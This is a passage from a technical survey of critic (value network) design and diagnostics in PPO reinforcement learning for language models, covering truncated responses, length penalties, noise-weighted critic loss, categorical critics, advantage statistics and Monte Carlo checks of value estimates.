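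There is less agreement about the policy's λ. *Start Classifying* (2026), which tests a different loss for the critic, found that λ = 1 worked best for the policy in its setting, whereas Yuan and colleagues found it the worst of the four values. *EasyPPO*, *T1* and Hu and colleagues also use λ = 1 for the policy. Response length is one possible reason for the difference. The maths responses in *Start Classifying* had at most 3,072 tokens, and less variance can build up over shorter responses. All of these systems use λ = 1 for the critic.

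### Truncated responses

When a response reaches the length limit, the verifier usually scores the unfinished answer as a failure. Teams that use GRPO often leave these truncated responses out of the policy's update, since the score is weak evidence of how good the reasoning was. *EasyPPO* argues that a PPO run should still keep them in the critic's training data.

Let $C$ be the event that a response finishes. A critic that trains only on finished responses learns to predict $\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]$, the average reward among them. If the policy's update leaves out truncated responses too, its expected value, treating the whole response as one action $y$, is

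$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mathbb{E}[R\mid C])\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big|\,C\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid C].$$

The policy is then maximizing its reward on the responses it finishes, and failing to finish costs it nothing.

Suppose the policy chooses with equal probability between two methods. The short one always finishes and is correct 60 percent of the time. The long one finishes only 20 percent of the time but is then correct 90 percent of the time. If truncated responses earn 0, the short method earns 0.6 on average and the long one earns 0.18. The last column shows the expected update to the log-odds of choosing the short method, per sampled response:

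| Truncated responses | Critic's prediction | Expected update |
|---|---|---|
| kept for both networks | 0.39 | +0.105 |
| left out for the policy only | 0.39 | +0.027 |
| left out for both | 0.65 | −0.025 |

Leaving truncated responses out of both networks' updates trains the policy to prefer the method that earns less than a third as much. Keeping them in the critic's updates lowers its prediction from 0.65 to 0.39, so finished responses get higher advantages and the policy update favours finishing. The effect is much weaker than with no filtering, because the policy never trains directly on its truncated failures.

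*EasyPPO* tested all three options on coding problems that award partial scores. The policy was a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B model with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When both networks skipped truncated responses, the reward among finished responses rose, but almost every response ended up truncated and the overall reward stayed low. When neither network skipped them, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Skipping them for the policy alone gave the highest reward and the fewest truncated responses overall, although truncation spiked and the reward fell near step 160.

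On maths problems, leaving truncated responses out for both the policy and the critic again led to more truncation and lower scores. But leaving them out for the policy alone was no better than keeping them. That run also collapsed eventually, and its best AIME 2024 score was 60.7, compared with 64.1 for PPO without filtering. The evidence therefore supports keeping truncated responses for the critic but is mixed on whether the policy should skip them.

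The same problem could arise in human-feedback training, since the proof doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. A run that filters by length should log the share of truncated responses and the average reward over all responses. The average reward over finished responses alone can rise while the run is failing.

### Length penalties in JustRL II

Some runs subtract a penalty from the reward of overlong responses, and the critic can be trained to predict the reward with or without that penalty. According to *EasyPPO*, JustRL II leaves length penalties out of the critic's training. This recipe from the MiniCPM RL Team trains small models to reason over as many as 128,000 tokens. It keeps GRPO's groups of eight responses per prompt but adds a critic. OpenBMB's *JustRL II base model* reports that the critic starts from the policy's weights, with its bias set to match the average pass rate,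 and that the advantages use a length-adaptive λ.

Leaving out the length penalty removes one reason for the critic's target to change. In the team's GRPO baseline, the average response grew from about 30,000 tokens to 45,000–50,000, and the share of truncated responses rose from about 1 percent to 6–8 percent. The expected penalty would have grown too, even on prompts where the success rate stayed the same. Without the penalty, the critic predicts only the chance of a correct answer, which is easy to compare with a group's pass rate.

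However, the critic no longer subtracts the expected part of the penalty, so the advantages are noisier. At λ = 1, the average policy gradient is still correct. With λ below 1, as in JustRL II, little of the penalty reaches tokens far from the end, because the later predictions that replace the observed reward don't include it. EV for such a critic should use returns without the penalty, because otherwise it counts the penalties as prediction errors.

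The 2-billion-parameter model rose from about 61 to 81 percent on AIME 2025 in 334 steps, while the GRPO baseline levelled off at about 74 percent. The MiniCPM RL Team describes this as a comparison on the same data, but it mentions roughly 100,000 unfiltered problems when describing the baseline, while the full recipe uses 32,412 filtered ones. The data may therefore explain part of the gap. The two runs also differ in several parts of the algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalty.

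### Prompts with noisy returns

Returns vary more on some prompts than on others, and the noisiest prompts can dominate the critic's updates. *EasyPPO* shows this for the critic's last layer, $V = w^\top h$, where $h$ is the hidden state. With a loss of $\tfrac12(V-R)^2$, the gradient is $g=(V-R)h$. If the returns from this state have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2=\|h\|^2\big[(V-\mu)^2+\sigma^2\big].$$

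The cross term disappears because $R-\mu$ has mean zero. The average gradient is $(V-\mu)h$, so noise in $R$ doesn't affect what the critic would learn from unlimited data. But it changes the size of individual gradients, and therefore which prompts dominate a finite batch.

For example, the return variance is 0.25 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and about 0.02 for one that it solves 98 percent of the time. If the critic is off by 0.1 on both, its predictions need equally large corrections, but the first prompt's gradients are typically three times as large. As the critic improves, the error term shrinks but the noise term doesn't, so the imbalance grows. The imbalance can be even larger when scores are continuous. *EasyPPO* gives the example of optimizing GPU programs, where some tasks allow almost no speedup and others more than a hundredfold.

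*EasyPPO* divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its returns, which makes the noise term equal to 1 for every prompt. It estimates the standard deviation from the group of responses to that prompt, puts a lower limit on the estimate so that groups with identical returns don't get unlimited weight, and scales the weights so that they average 1. A weight that is fixed for each prompt doesn't change the best prediction.

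The estimated weights introduce some bias, because they depend on the same returns that the critic is learning to predict. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 90 percent of the time and a run samples groups of 16. Some groups will contain no failures by chance, and these get the largest weight. With the limit that *EasyPPO* proposes for 0/1 rewards, the critic would learn to predict about 0.93 instead of 0.90. On a prompt with a 10 percent success rate, it would learn to predict about 0.07. *EasyPPO* acknowledges this possible bias and reports that the method works well anyway. A running estimate of each prompt's variance from earlier batches would avoid the bias.

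The researchers analyzed 512 responses at each of three checkpoints to check the effect on gradients. On the coding task, noisier prompts had larger gradients, especially at later checkpoints, and weighting mostly removed this pattern. The results on maths were less consistent, and some very large gradients remained on both tasks.

In human-feedback training, the spread of reward-model scores probably varies by prompt too, so the same weighting could help. The weighting requires several responses per prompt, or a record of each prompt's earlier scores.

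### How many mini-batches to use

The remaining outliers matter because most runs clip the critic's gradient by its total norm. One very large gradient can trigger the clip and shrink the contribution of every other response in the same mini-batch. Using more mini-batches limits this effect to fewer responses. *EasyPPO* shows that with $K$ mini-batches per batch and a clipping limit of $c$, a single response can change the average clipped gradient by at most $2c/K$. But smaller mini-batches average out less noise, so the variance of each mini-batch's gradient grows in proportion to $K$.

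The researchers tried 1 to 16 mini-batches on the coding task, with 512 responses per batch, and lowered the learning rate as the number of updates increased. Explained variance became positive sooner with more mini-batches, but later in training it was highest with four or eight. They chose four as the default.

Without the noise weighting, more updates were harmful. The policy's score dropped and then recovered with one mini-batch, but it collapsed and stayed low with four. With the weighting, both settings kept their gains.

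The 12 updates in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* need not conflict with this, because its mini-batches contained about 680 responses each, more than the whole batch of 512 in the *EasyPPO* coding runs. Splitting 512 responses into 12 mini-batches would leave only about 43 in each. The number of responses per mini-batch is therefore a better setting to copy than the number of updates.

### Results from EasyPPO

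The full *EasyPPO* method skips truncated responses for the policy only, weights the critic's loss by noise and uses four critic mini-batches. These are the best validation scores from each run:

| Method | Coding | AIME 2024 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| PPO, truncated responses left out for the policy | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| PPO with a categorical critic | 10.4 | 63.1 | 42.3 |
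| *VAPO*, without its extra loss on correct answers | 5.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
| *EasyPPO* | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

*EasyPPO* scored highest on all three tasks, but it beat the second-best method by only 0.9 to 1.5 points, with one run per method and task. The methods differed more in stability, which their best scores don't show. All four other methods collapsed on at least one task, and three fell to nearly zero on the search task, where the model must look up information over several turns.

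The researchers repeated the coding experiment with three different critic initializations. None of the three *EasyPPO* runs collapsed, while two of the three runs of PPO that excluded truncated responses from the policy update did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if two of the six runs were going to collapse regardless of the method, there would be a one-in-five chance that neither was an *EasyPPO* run.

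### Categorical critics

Another way to improve the critic is to keep its targets and change its loss. *Start Classifying* replaces the critic's single output with a probability distribution over 101 possible values, called bins. The value estimate is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities. GAE and the policy's update stay the same.

For 0/1 rewards, the bins cover the range from −0.1 to 1.1, so each is about 0.012 wide. The method turns each return into a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.009, which spreads the target over two or three neighbouring bins. This is called the HL-Gauss loss. The critic then minimizes the cross-entropy

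$$-\sum_{i=1}^{101} q_i \log p_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the target's probability for bin $i$ and $p_i$ is the critic's. If 70 percent of responses from a prefix succeed, the best prediction puts about 70 percent of the probability near 1 and 30 percent near 0, with an average of 0.7. That is also the best prediction under squared error, so any benefit has to come from easier optimization or better generalization.

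The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a verifier. The scores are averages over five sets of competition problems:

| Critic | Average accuracy | Solved in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| squared error | 15.9 | 38.5 |
| two bins, correct or incorrect | 15.5 | 45.7 |
| 101 bins, nearest bin only | 14.9 | 43.6 |
| 101 bins, split between the two nearest | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| 101 bins, HL-Gauss | 18.7 | 48.1 |

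HL-Gauss also beat squared error by 1.9 points with a different 4-billion-parameter model, by 1.7 points on maths with tools, and by 2.2 points on search.

The comparison doesn't clearly show why. *Start Classifying* suggests that smoothing the targets helps, but HL-Gauss with standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.024 scored 17.0 and 16.5, less than the unsmoothed critic that splits each target between two bins. With λ = 1 and 0/1 rewards, the two unsmoothed critics with 101 bins have nearly identical targets if they use the same bins, because the split version puts about 92 percent of the probability in the nearest bin. Yet their average scores differ by 2.7 points, almost as much as the gain from HL-Gauss over squared error. Variation between runs may account for a good part of these differences.

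*EasyPPO*, by a different team, tested the categorical critic separately and found that it did better than plain PPO on search but worse on coding and slightly worse on AIME.

*Start Classifying* also measured the critics directly, by sampling 256 continuations from each of 7,680 partial solutions to AIME 2024 problems. HL-Gauss had a 19 percent lower Brier score, a measure of squared error for predicted probabilities, than the squared-error critic. The improvement was largest where the true value was below 0.5, because the squared-error critic was much too optimistic there. HL-Gauss was better calibrated, but it was not better at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones. The reported advantages imply that, by step 300, the squared-error critic predicted 0.77 on average for correct responses and 0.60 for incorrect ones. The averages for HL-Gauss were 0.54 and 0.47, less than half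 as far apart.

A categorical critic needs a range that covers every return it may have to predict. Such a range is easy to set with 0/1 rewards but harder in human-feedback training, where reward-model scores have no natural limits and the KL penalty grows as the policy changes. The categorical critic's cross-entropy loss also isn't comparable with a squared-error value loss, so comparing the two kinds of critic requires logging the squared error and explained variance of the mean of its predicted distribution.

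## What a late or biased critic does to the advantages

When the policy improves faster than the critic learns, the critic's predictions are too low and the average advantage rises above zero. Other critic faults widen the spread of the advantages, make them trend up or down over the course of the response, or raise them on some prompts and lower them on others. These patterns are clearest before whitening, in the difference between return and prediction, $e_t = G_t - V(s_t)$, which is the advantage at λ = 1.

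| Fault | Pattern in $G_t - V(s_t)$ |
|---|---|
| late critic | mean above 0 while the policy improves, below 0 while it gets worse |
| noisy critic | larger spread |
| position bias | mean that changes along the response |
| prompt bias | mean above 0 on some prompts and below 0 on others |

With a perfect critic, the mean is 0 at every position and on every prompt, apart from sampling noise.

### The mean advantage of a late critic

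Suppose the policy's success rate rises by one percentage point per step, and training on each batch closes 10 percent of the gap between the critic's prediction and the true value. By the $d/\alpha$ rule for the critic's lag, the gap settles at 0.01/0.10 = 0.10. The critic ends up ten points behind, and at λ = 1 the mean advantage is +0.10. In the following example, the critic starts out correct and the policy stops improving at step 40:

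| Step | Success rate | Prediction | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.335 | +0.065 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.412 | +0.088 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.601 | +0.099 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.666 | +0.034 |

The mean advantage depends on how fast the policy improves as well as how fast the critic learns. With the same critic and a policy that gains a tenth of a point per step, the mean settles at +0.01. A mean near zero can therefore come from a fast critic or from a policy that has stalled. Once the mean has settled, the share of the gap that the critic closes per step is the recent rise in average return per step divided by the mean advantage, here 0.01/0.10, or 10 percent.

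A single batch may be too small to show the lag. At a success rate of 50 percent, the average return of 128 responses has a standard error of about 0.044, so a mean advantage of +0.10 is just over two standard errors from zero. Averaging over ten batches makes the lag obvious.

With λ below 1, a late critic is hard to detect from the advantages that train the policy. If every prediction is too low by $b$, the errors cancel in all the TD errors except the last, so a token with $n$ tokens after it gets an extra advantage of only $\lambda^n b$. At λ = 0.95, the average over a 1,000-token response is 2 percent of $b$. For $b = 0.1$, the mean advantage is +0.002, nearly all of it from the last few dozen tokens. Runs with a low λ should therefore log $G_t - V(s_t)$ as well as the advantages.

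### The spread

At λ = 1, the variance of the advantages is (1 − EV) times the variance of the returns, so an EV of −3 makes it four times the variance of the returns. Unlike EV, the spread of the advantages is still meaningful when the returns barely vary.

Noise in the critic makes individual updates less reliable, but doesn't necessarily give the advantages the wrong sign. With 0/1 rewards, λ = 1 and predictions between 0 and 1, a correct response never gets a negative advantage and a wrong one never gets a positive advantage. The signs can be wrong only when predictions leave that range, as when a prediction of 1.2 gives a correct response an advantage of −0.2. So the share of predictions outside the possible range of returns is worth logging too.

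Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested whether such predictions matter. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, with a 0/1 verifier and λ = 0.99. With an ordinary linear head, some predictions left the range from 0 to 1 and the reward was unstable. They then passed the head's output $z$ through a function that can't leave the range,

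$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan z\right),$$

and the reward rose steadily towards 1. This fix needs a known reward range, which human-feedback training usually lacks.

### The position profile

Averaging $G_t - V(s_t)$ by token position, as during warmup, reveals other faults besides the early positive bias of a critic started from a reward model, such as ignoring response length. Suppose half the responses to a prompt finish within 2,000 tokens and 60 percent of those are correct, while the other half run to 4,000 tokens and 20 percent are correct. If the critic predicts the overall average of 0.4 everywhere, the mean error is 0 up to token 2,000 and −0.2 after it. A critic that learned during warmup to treat length as a sign of failure can instead have a positive mean error on late tokens.

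Averaging by position can also hide large errors that cancel across responses. Li and colleagues found critics whose predictions stayed comparatively flat within a response while the true value, estimated from sampled continuations, changed sharply. If such a critic's predictions are too high on some responses and too low on others, the profile averaged by position can be flat.

These errors still affect which tokens get the most credit. At λ = 1, with a single reward at the end, the advantages at two positions in the same response differ only by the change in prediction:

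$$\hat A_{t_2} - \hat A_{t_1} = V(s_{t_1}) - V(s_{t_2}).$$

If the true value drops between two positions, the later token should have the higher advantage. In an example from *TPPO* (2026), the critic predicted a rise of 0.036 where the true value dropped, which reversed the order of the two advantages.

### The sign on each prompt

Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, but the critic predicts 0.5 for all of them. The mean advantage over the batch is 0 and the position profile can be flat, but the mean is +0.4 on the easy prompts and −0.4 on the hard ones. Nine out of ten responses get a positive advantage on the easy prompts and a negative one on the hard prompts.

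In human-feedback training, a prompt bias can also give individual responses advantages with the wrong sign. Suppose the scores for one prompt are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the critic's estimate is a full point too low. About 98 percent of the responses then get a positive advantage, including nearly all of those that are worse than average for that prompt. At λ = 1 the plain policy gradient is still right on average, but with only a few responses per prompt, an update can mostly reinforce whichever responses were sampled.

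Grouping prompts by their success rate in the current batch creates this pattern even with a perfect critic. If a prompt has a true success rate of 50 percent and six of its eight responses happen to be correct, the mean advantage for that group is +0.25. Grouping by success rates from earlier batches avoids this problem. Grouping by the critic's predictions wouldn't reveal the fault in the example, because the critic gives every prompt the same prediction.

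### What whitening removes and what it leaves

Whitening subtracts the same number from every advantage in the batch. If the critic is ten points too low everywhere, this removes the whole offset at λ = 1.

Real policies improve faster on some prompts than on others, though. Suppose the success rate rises by two points per step on half the prompts and stays the same on the rest, and the critic closes 10 percent of each gap per step. If both halves have the same number of tokens, subtracting the batch mean of +0.10 gives:

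| Prompts | Mean advantage | After subtracting the batch mean |
|---|---|---|
| improving | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| unchanged | 0 | −0.10 |

The critic was right about the unchanged prompts, but their advantages are now too low. If the policy solves one of these prompts 95 percent of the time, the advantage of a correct answer falls from +0.05 to −0.05. Offsets that depend on position also remain.

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation hides critic noise from the log, because whitened advantages always have a standard deviation of 1. It also weakens the learning signal. At an EV of −3, the advantages have twice the standard deviation of the returns, so after whitening, the difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer is half as large as with a constant baseline.

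When the policy almost always succeeds on its prompts, whitening has the opposite effect. At a success rate of 99 percent, the returns have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so with a good critic, whitening multiplies the remaining advantages by ten or more. Qi and colleagues argue that this turns estimation noise into large updates when the updates should be shrinking. On their small set of problems, training without whitening reached a similar reward with less overfitting, as measured on AIME 2025. On about 40,300 problems, removing whitening helped only modestly.

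### How these errors reach the gradient

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* measured how critic noise and bias affect the policy gradient on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers estimated the true policy gradient from about two million episodes and compared it with the gradients from PPO and GRPO. They approximate the expected cosine similarity between a batch's gradient and the true one as

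$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $B$ is the number of episodes in the batch, $c$ is the cosine between the method's average gradient and the true gradient, and $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient divided by the squared length of its average. At λ = 1, a noisy critic raises $\nu$ but leaves $c$ at 1. With λ below 1, critic errors can also lower $c$. For example, if $c$ = 0.9 and $\nu$ = 1,000, the similarity is 0.64 with 1,000 episodes and 0.87 with 16,000, but it can never exceed 0.9.

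All the PPO variants in this comparison used λ below 1 and had a lower $c$ than GRPO from update 500 to 5,000. The variant that relied most on the critic lost more alignment as training went on. PPO had the lower $\nu$ in 66 of 90 comparisons, so in the other 24 the critic added bias without reducing noise. These measurements come from one training run per variant with a small network, and the researchers didn't repeat them on language models.

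### EVPO's experiments with critic noise

*EVPO* tested whether a noisy critic hinders policy training, using a 3-billion-parameter language model in two small games. In Sokoban, the model pushes one box onto a target on a 6×6 grid. In FrozenLake, it crosses a 4×4 grid with holes, where each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a penalty of 0.1 for badly formatted answers. The runs used λ = 1, so critic errors should have added noise but no bias to the plain policy gradient.

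In an ordinary PPO run on Sokoban, EV stayed near or below 0 for about the first 150 of 500 steps. During those steps, the policy's gradient norms were high and its success rate was low and unstable. This is only a correlation. The model solved just 14 percent of the puzzles before training, so its success rate would have started low with any critic.

To test causation, the researchers trained a policy and critic on FrozenLake for 200 steps, until performance converged. They then trained from that checkpoint for another 150 steps, adding random noise to every critic output. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, compared with an average absolute state value of about 0.5. More noise led to lower validation success, and at a standard deviation of 10 the policy collapsed completely.

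*EVPO* treats this as confirmation that a negative EV signals a harmful critic. The experiment does show that critic noise can cause a policy to decline, but it doesn't show that the harm starts at an EV of 0. Returns between −0.1 and 1 have a variance of at most about 0.30, and independent noise adds its full variance to the residual. This puts an upper limit on EV at each noise level:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Highest possible EV |
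|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 |
| 1 | −2.3 |
| 3 | −29 |
| 10 | −330 |

EV was already well below zero at a noise level of 1, yet the complete collapse came only at 10.

The researchers also tried removing critic noise early in training. In one intervention, they replaced the critic's prediction with the batch's mean return for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake. They kept training the critic during those steps and used its predictions afterwards. In the other, they trained only the critic for 200 steps before the policy's first update. Both interventions made learning faster and more stable in both games.

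*EVPO* attributes these gains to lower critic noise, but other explanations are possible. *EVPO* elsewhere defines the batch mean over responses to a single prompt. If this experiment used the same definition, the replacement also gave the policy's update information about each prompt's difficulty. The 50 steps on Sokoban covered only a third of the low-EV phase. The 200-step warmup was as long as the whole ordinary FrozenLake run, so it roughly doubled the number of responses needed. Each comparison used the same seed for both runs, which removes one source of difference but doesn't show how much the results vary between seeds.

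Improving EV doesn't always help the policy. In pathfinding runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, *T1* raised the critic's learning rate from 10 times the policy's to 20 times. EV rose from −39 to +0.11, but the reward stayed flat, and the team turned to the training data. *T1* and *EVPO* both tested automatically scored tasks, and *EVPO* notes that EV may behave differently with learned reward models.

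### Whether critic faults give early warning

A useful early warning has to appear before the reward or evaluation score falls and be rare in healthy runs. Most of the evidence supports only the weaker claim that critic quality affects the policy.

The best example of a critic fault that preceded the policy's decline is the position bias that Yuan and colleagues traced to the critic's starting weights. The bias existed before the policy's first update, and responses then shortened and accuracy fell. After they pretrained the critic, the slope in the advantages largely disappeared and response length no longer collapsed. This is good evidence that the critic caused the decline, though it comes from a single setup. Because the decline began immediately, the position profile would have been useful as a check before training rather than as an alarm during it.

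Two comparisons in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a late critic hurts performance. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on tasks with verifiable answers, using one response per prompt and updating the policy as responses arrived. Updating the critic twice per batch gave better results than updating it once, which they attribute to a single update being too slow to track the policy. They also tried replacing the critic with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards. This baseline lags behind the policy because those rewards are on average 4.5 visits old when the prompt comes up again. It performed decently but fell well short of the critic. Hou and colleagues don't report a rise in the mean advantage before a decline in either comparison.

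Critic statistics sometimes change at the same time as the policy's progress. *EVPO*'s method switches to the batch mean when EV is not positive. On FrozenLake, its critic became less useful again around step 80, just as training stagnated. *EVPO* suggests that the critic got worse, and EV dropped, because the policy had entered a difficult region. In *Knowing When to Ask*, the critic and the policy improved together. The segment-based method overtook PPO as held-out EV passed 0.60, at about step 100 for a 7-billion-parameter model and step 150 for a 3-billion one. There were only two runs, and both improved over time, so many other measurements could have crossed some threshold at the same points.

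Some failures also don't show up in EV. On the search task in *EasyPPO*, ordinary PPO and *VAPO* both declined, and their EV had large negative swings. The policy trained with the categorical critic also declined on that task, but the critic's EV stayed positive. On coding, that critic's EV approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed. There was only one run per method and task, so these results can't show how often a fall in EV precedes a collapse.

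The critic may not be the cause of a collapse. When Qi and colleagues trained with λ = 1, PPO's reward rose and then collapsed. Training became stable when they limited how much each token's probability could change, instead of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. They had not yet changed the critic, so the problem was probably in the policy's update.

EV can also fall while the policy is improving, so treating every drop as a warning would produce false alarms. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) trained small networks on a simulated landing task. EV rose early in training, fell briefly and then rose again. It fell around the time the policy began to land consistently and its episodes became much shorter.

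*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows how to test an early warning of collapse properly, although its agents used GRPO and had no critic. The agents received an extra reward for accurate predictions, and some runs collapsed. The warning rule required a decline in the policy's entropy (the randomness of its choices), a prediction score of at least 0.95, and episodes at 95 percent or more of the maximum length. The researchers set these thresholds on four collapsed runs and did not change them afterward. The rule detected three other collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

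None of the critic studies above reports a test like this. A team with logs from earlier runs could use some of them to set limits for the mean, spread and position profile of the advantages, then count detections and false alarms on the rest. Until such a test is done, a critic alarm is a good reason to inspect a run, but not to stop it automatically.

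## Checking the critic inside a single response

A critic can have a high explained variance over a batch without ever noticing the step at which a response goes wrong. Suppose again that the policy solves half of its prompts 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that one step at the midpoint of each response settles the outcome, so the true value jumps to 1 or 0 there. Here a perfect critic competes with one that outputs the prompt's success rate at every token:

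| Critic | EV, first half | EV, second half | EV, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt's success rate throughout | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| perfect | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The flat critic's explained variance (EV) is well above 0, the score of a constant prediction, but the critic has learned only which prompts are easy. At λ = 1, it gives every token of a response the same advantage, as GRPO's group mean does. Splitting EV by position helps only if the highest achievable EV in the second half of the response is known, and in a real run it usually isn't. Checking whether the critic's predictions reflect decisive steps requires the true values of individual prefixes.

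### The Monte Carlo check

A language model can restart from any point in a response, because the prompt and the text so far are the whole state. This makes it possible to estimate the true value of a prefix by sampling:

1. Save the policy and the critic at one checkpoint, and sample responses to a fixed set of prompts. Include some prompts that the run hasn't trained on.
2. Choose several prefixes from each response, for example at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of its length, or at the ends of reasoning steps.
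3. Sample K new continuations from each prefix with the current policy and the training run's sampling settings.
4. Score the continuations as in training and average their returns. This average is the Monte Carlo value.
5. Compare it with the critic's prediction at the same prefix, and compare the changes between neighbouring prefixes too.

The length limit should apply to the prefix and continuation together. Li and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 new tokens after every prefix, whereas in training that limit covered the whole response. A long response therefore had more tokens in which to finish in the check than in training, which can raise its Monte Carlo values above what the critic should predict.

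For a 0/1 reward and a true success rate $p$, the standard error of the Monte Carlo value is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. The error of a change between two prefixes is larger, because both estimates are noisy. At a success rate of 0.5, where the errors are largest:

| Continuations per prefix | Standard error of a value | Standard error of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.177 |
| 64 | 0.0625 | 0.088 |
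| 256 | 0.031 | 0.044 |

With 16 continuations, a drop of 0.2 at one step could easily be noise. But 16 are enough to measure the critic's average error over many prefixes, because the noise adds a known amount to the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V-\hat V_{\text{MC}})^2\big] = (V-V^\pi)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{K}.$$

Subtracting $\hat V_{\text{MC}}(1-\hat V_{\text{MC}})/(K-1)$ at each prefix removes this noise on average. A team measuring the overall error should therefore use many prefixes with few continuations each, and save large $K$ for inspecting particular responses.

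In human-feedback training, each continuation's return is its reward-model score minus the KL penalties from the prefix onward. The standard error of the mean return over $K$ continuations is the standard deviation of those returns divided by $\sqrt K$. If the standard deviation is 1, 16 continuations give a standard error of 0.25.

A small check with 64 responses, five prefixes per response and 16 continuations per prefix needs 5,120 continuations. If the prefixes are evenly spaced, each continuation is about half a response long on average, so the check takes about as much sampling as five training batches of 512 responses.

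Published checks are much larger. *TPPO* used 64 prompts, eight responses per prompt, nine prefixes per response and 128 continuations per prefix. That is about 590,000 continuations for one critic at one checkpoint, and 5.9 million for two methods at five checkpoints. Continuations are shorter than full responses, but checking one checkpoint still took roughly as much sampling as 500 training batches. Li and colleagues reduced the sampling by starting with 128 continuations per prefix and adding more, up to 256, only where the estimate was still uncertain.

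### VinePPO's measurements of PPO critics

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used this check to find out why PPO's critic seemed to help so little on maths problems. They trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two datasets, with λ = 1 and a verifier that gave a reward of 0 or 1. They estimated the reference values by sampling 256 continuations from each reasoning step.

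Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the critics' explained variance (EV) was between 0.7 and 0.9. They computed it against Monte Carlo values, so random variation in individual returns didn't lower it and its ceiling was close to 1. A training log would show a lower EV because it uses ordinary returns. If the critic has no overall offset, the logged EV equals the EV against true values multiplied by the ceiling for ordinary returns. With a ceiling of 0.64, an EV of 0.8 against true values would appear in the log as 0.51.

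The same critics did poorly inside responses. For the 7-billion-parameter model on the harder dataset, the share of predictions within 0.05 of the reference value started low and rose to only about 65 percent. Predictions were high for some prefixes from which the policy almost always failed. The error grew over the course of the response, although the outcome should become easier to predict as more of the solution is written. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had memorized early steps, which resemble its training data, and couldn't generalize to the more varied later ones.

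They also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than picking at random. Monte Carlo estimates did much better on this test, so the steps differed enough to be worth ranking.

These results are compatible with a high EV because EV compares prefixes from many different problems, whose values range from 0 to 1. If those values have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the EV against true values is 0.8, the critic's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.18. Such errors are small compared with the differences between problems but large compared with the effect of a typical step. In the *VinePPO* data, most steps hardly changed the chance of success.

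A better-trained critic might have performed better. The listed settings give a single learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while later systems set the critic's learning rate to 2 to 15 times the policy's. But the 2026 studies below set it to four times the policy's and found similar problems.

### Value flattening

Li and colleagues call the mismatch between flat predictions and sharply changing true values "value flattening". They found it in a 4-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on maths problems, using λ = 1 and a 0/1 verifier. At several checkpoints, they plotted Monte Carlo values and the critic's predictions along individual correct and incorrect responses. The predictions often missed large jumps in the Monte Carlo values and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

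The plotted responses were chosen for their large jumps, so they don't show how common the problem is. But in a broader comparison of neighbouring prefixes, the changes in the critic's estimates also clustered near zero, while the changes in the Monte Carlo estimates varied widely.

During training, the critic became better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but a smaller share of the variation in its predictions was within individual responses. Explained variance over the whole batch could therefore rise while the predictions within each response became flatter.

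The same pattern appeared in FrozenLake, a small maze game where the researchers could compare the critic with reference values for every square. The critic's predictions were smoother and less accurate in larger mazes. The training settings were the same for every maze size, so the critics for larger mazes may have needed more training.

*TPPO* measured how often the critic's value and the Monte Carlo value moved in the same direction between prefixes a tenth of a response apart. It left out pairs with no change in the Monte Carlo value. Guessing would match the direction about 50 percent of the time. An ordinary PPO critic matched it 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 percent at the last.

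Even a perfect critic would score below 100 percent on this test, because the Monte Carlo direction is unreliable for small changes. *TPPO* therefore also reports results for changes larger than one standard error. About a third of the pairs with no real change would still pass that filter, so it removes only some of the noise. In a separate comparison with a fixed policy, an ordinary critic scored 50.5 percent without the filter and 51.2 percent with it. This study and the one on value flattening share several researchers, so they aren't fully independent.

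### Why the critic's predictions might flatten

With λ = 1 and one reward at the end, every token of a response has the same target $R$. Li and colleagues split the critic's loss on a response into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average over the response. The left-hand term on the right side is the error of the average prediction. The other is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalizes any movement away from the average.

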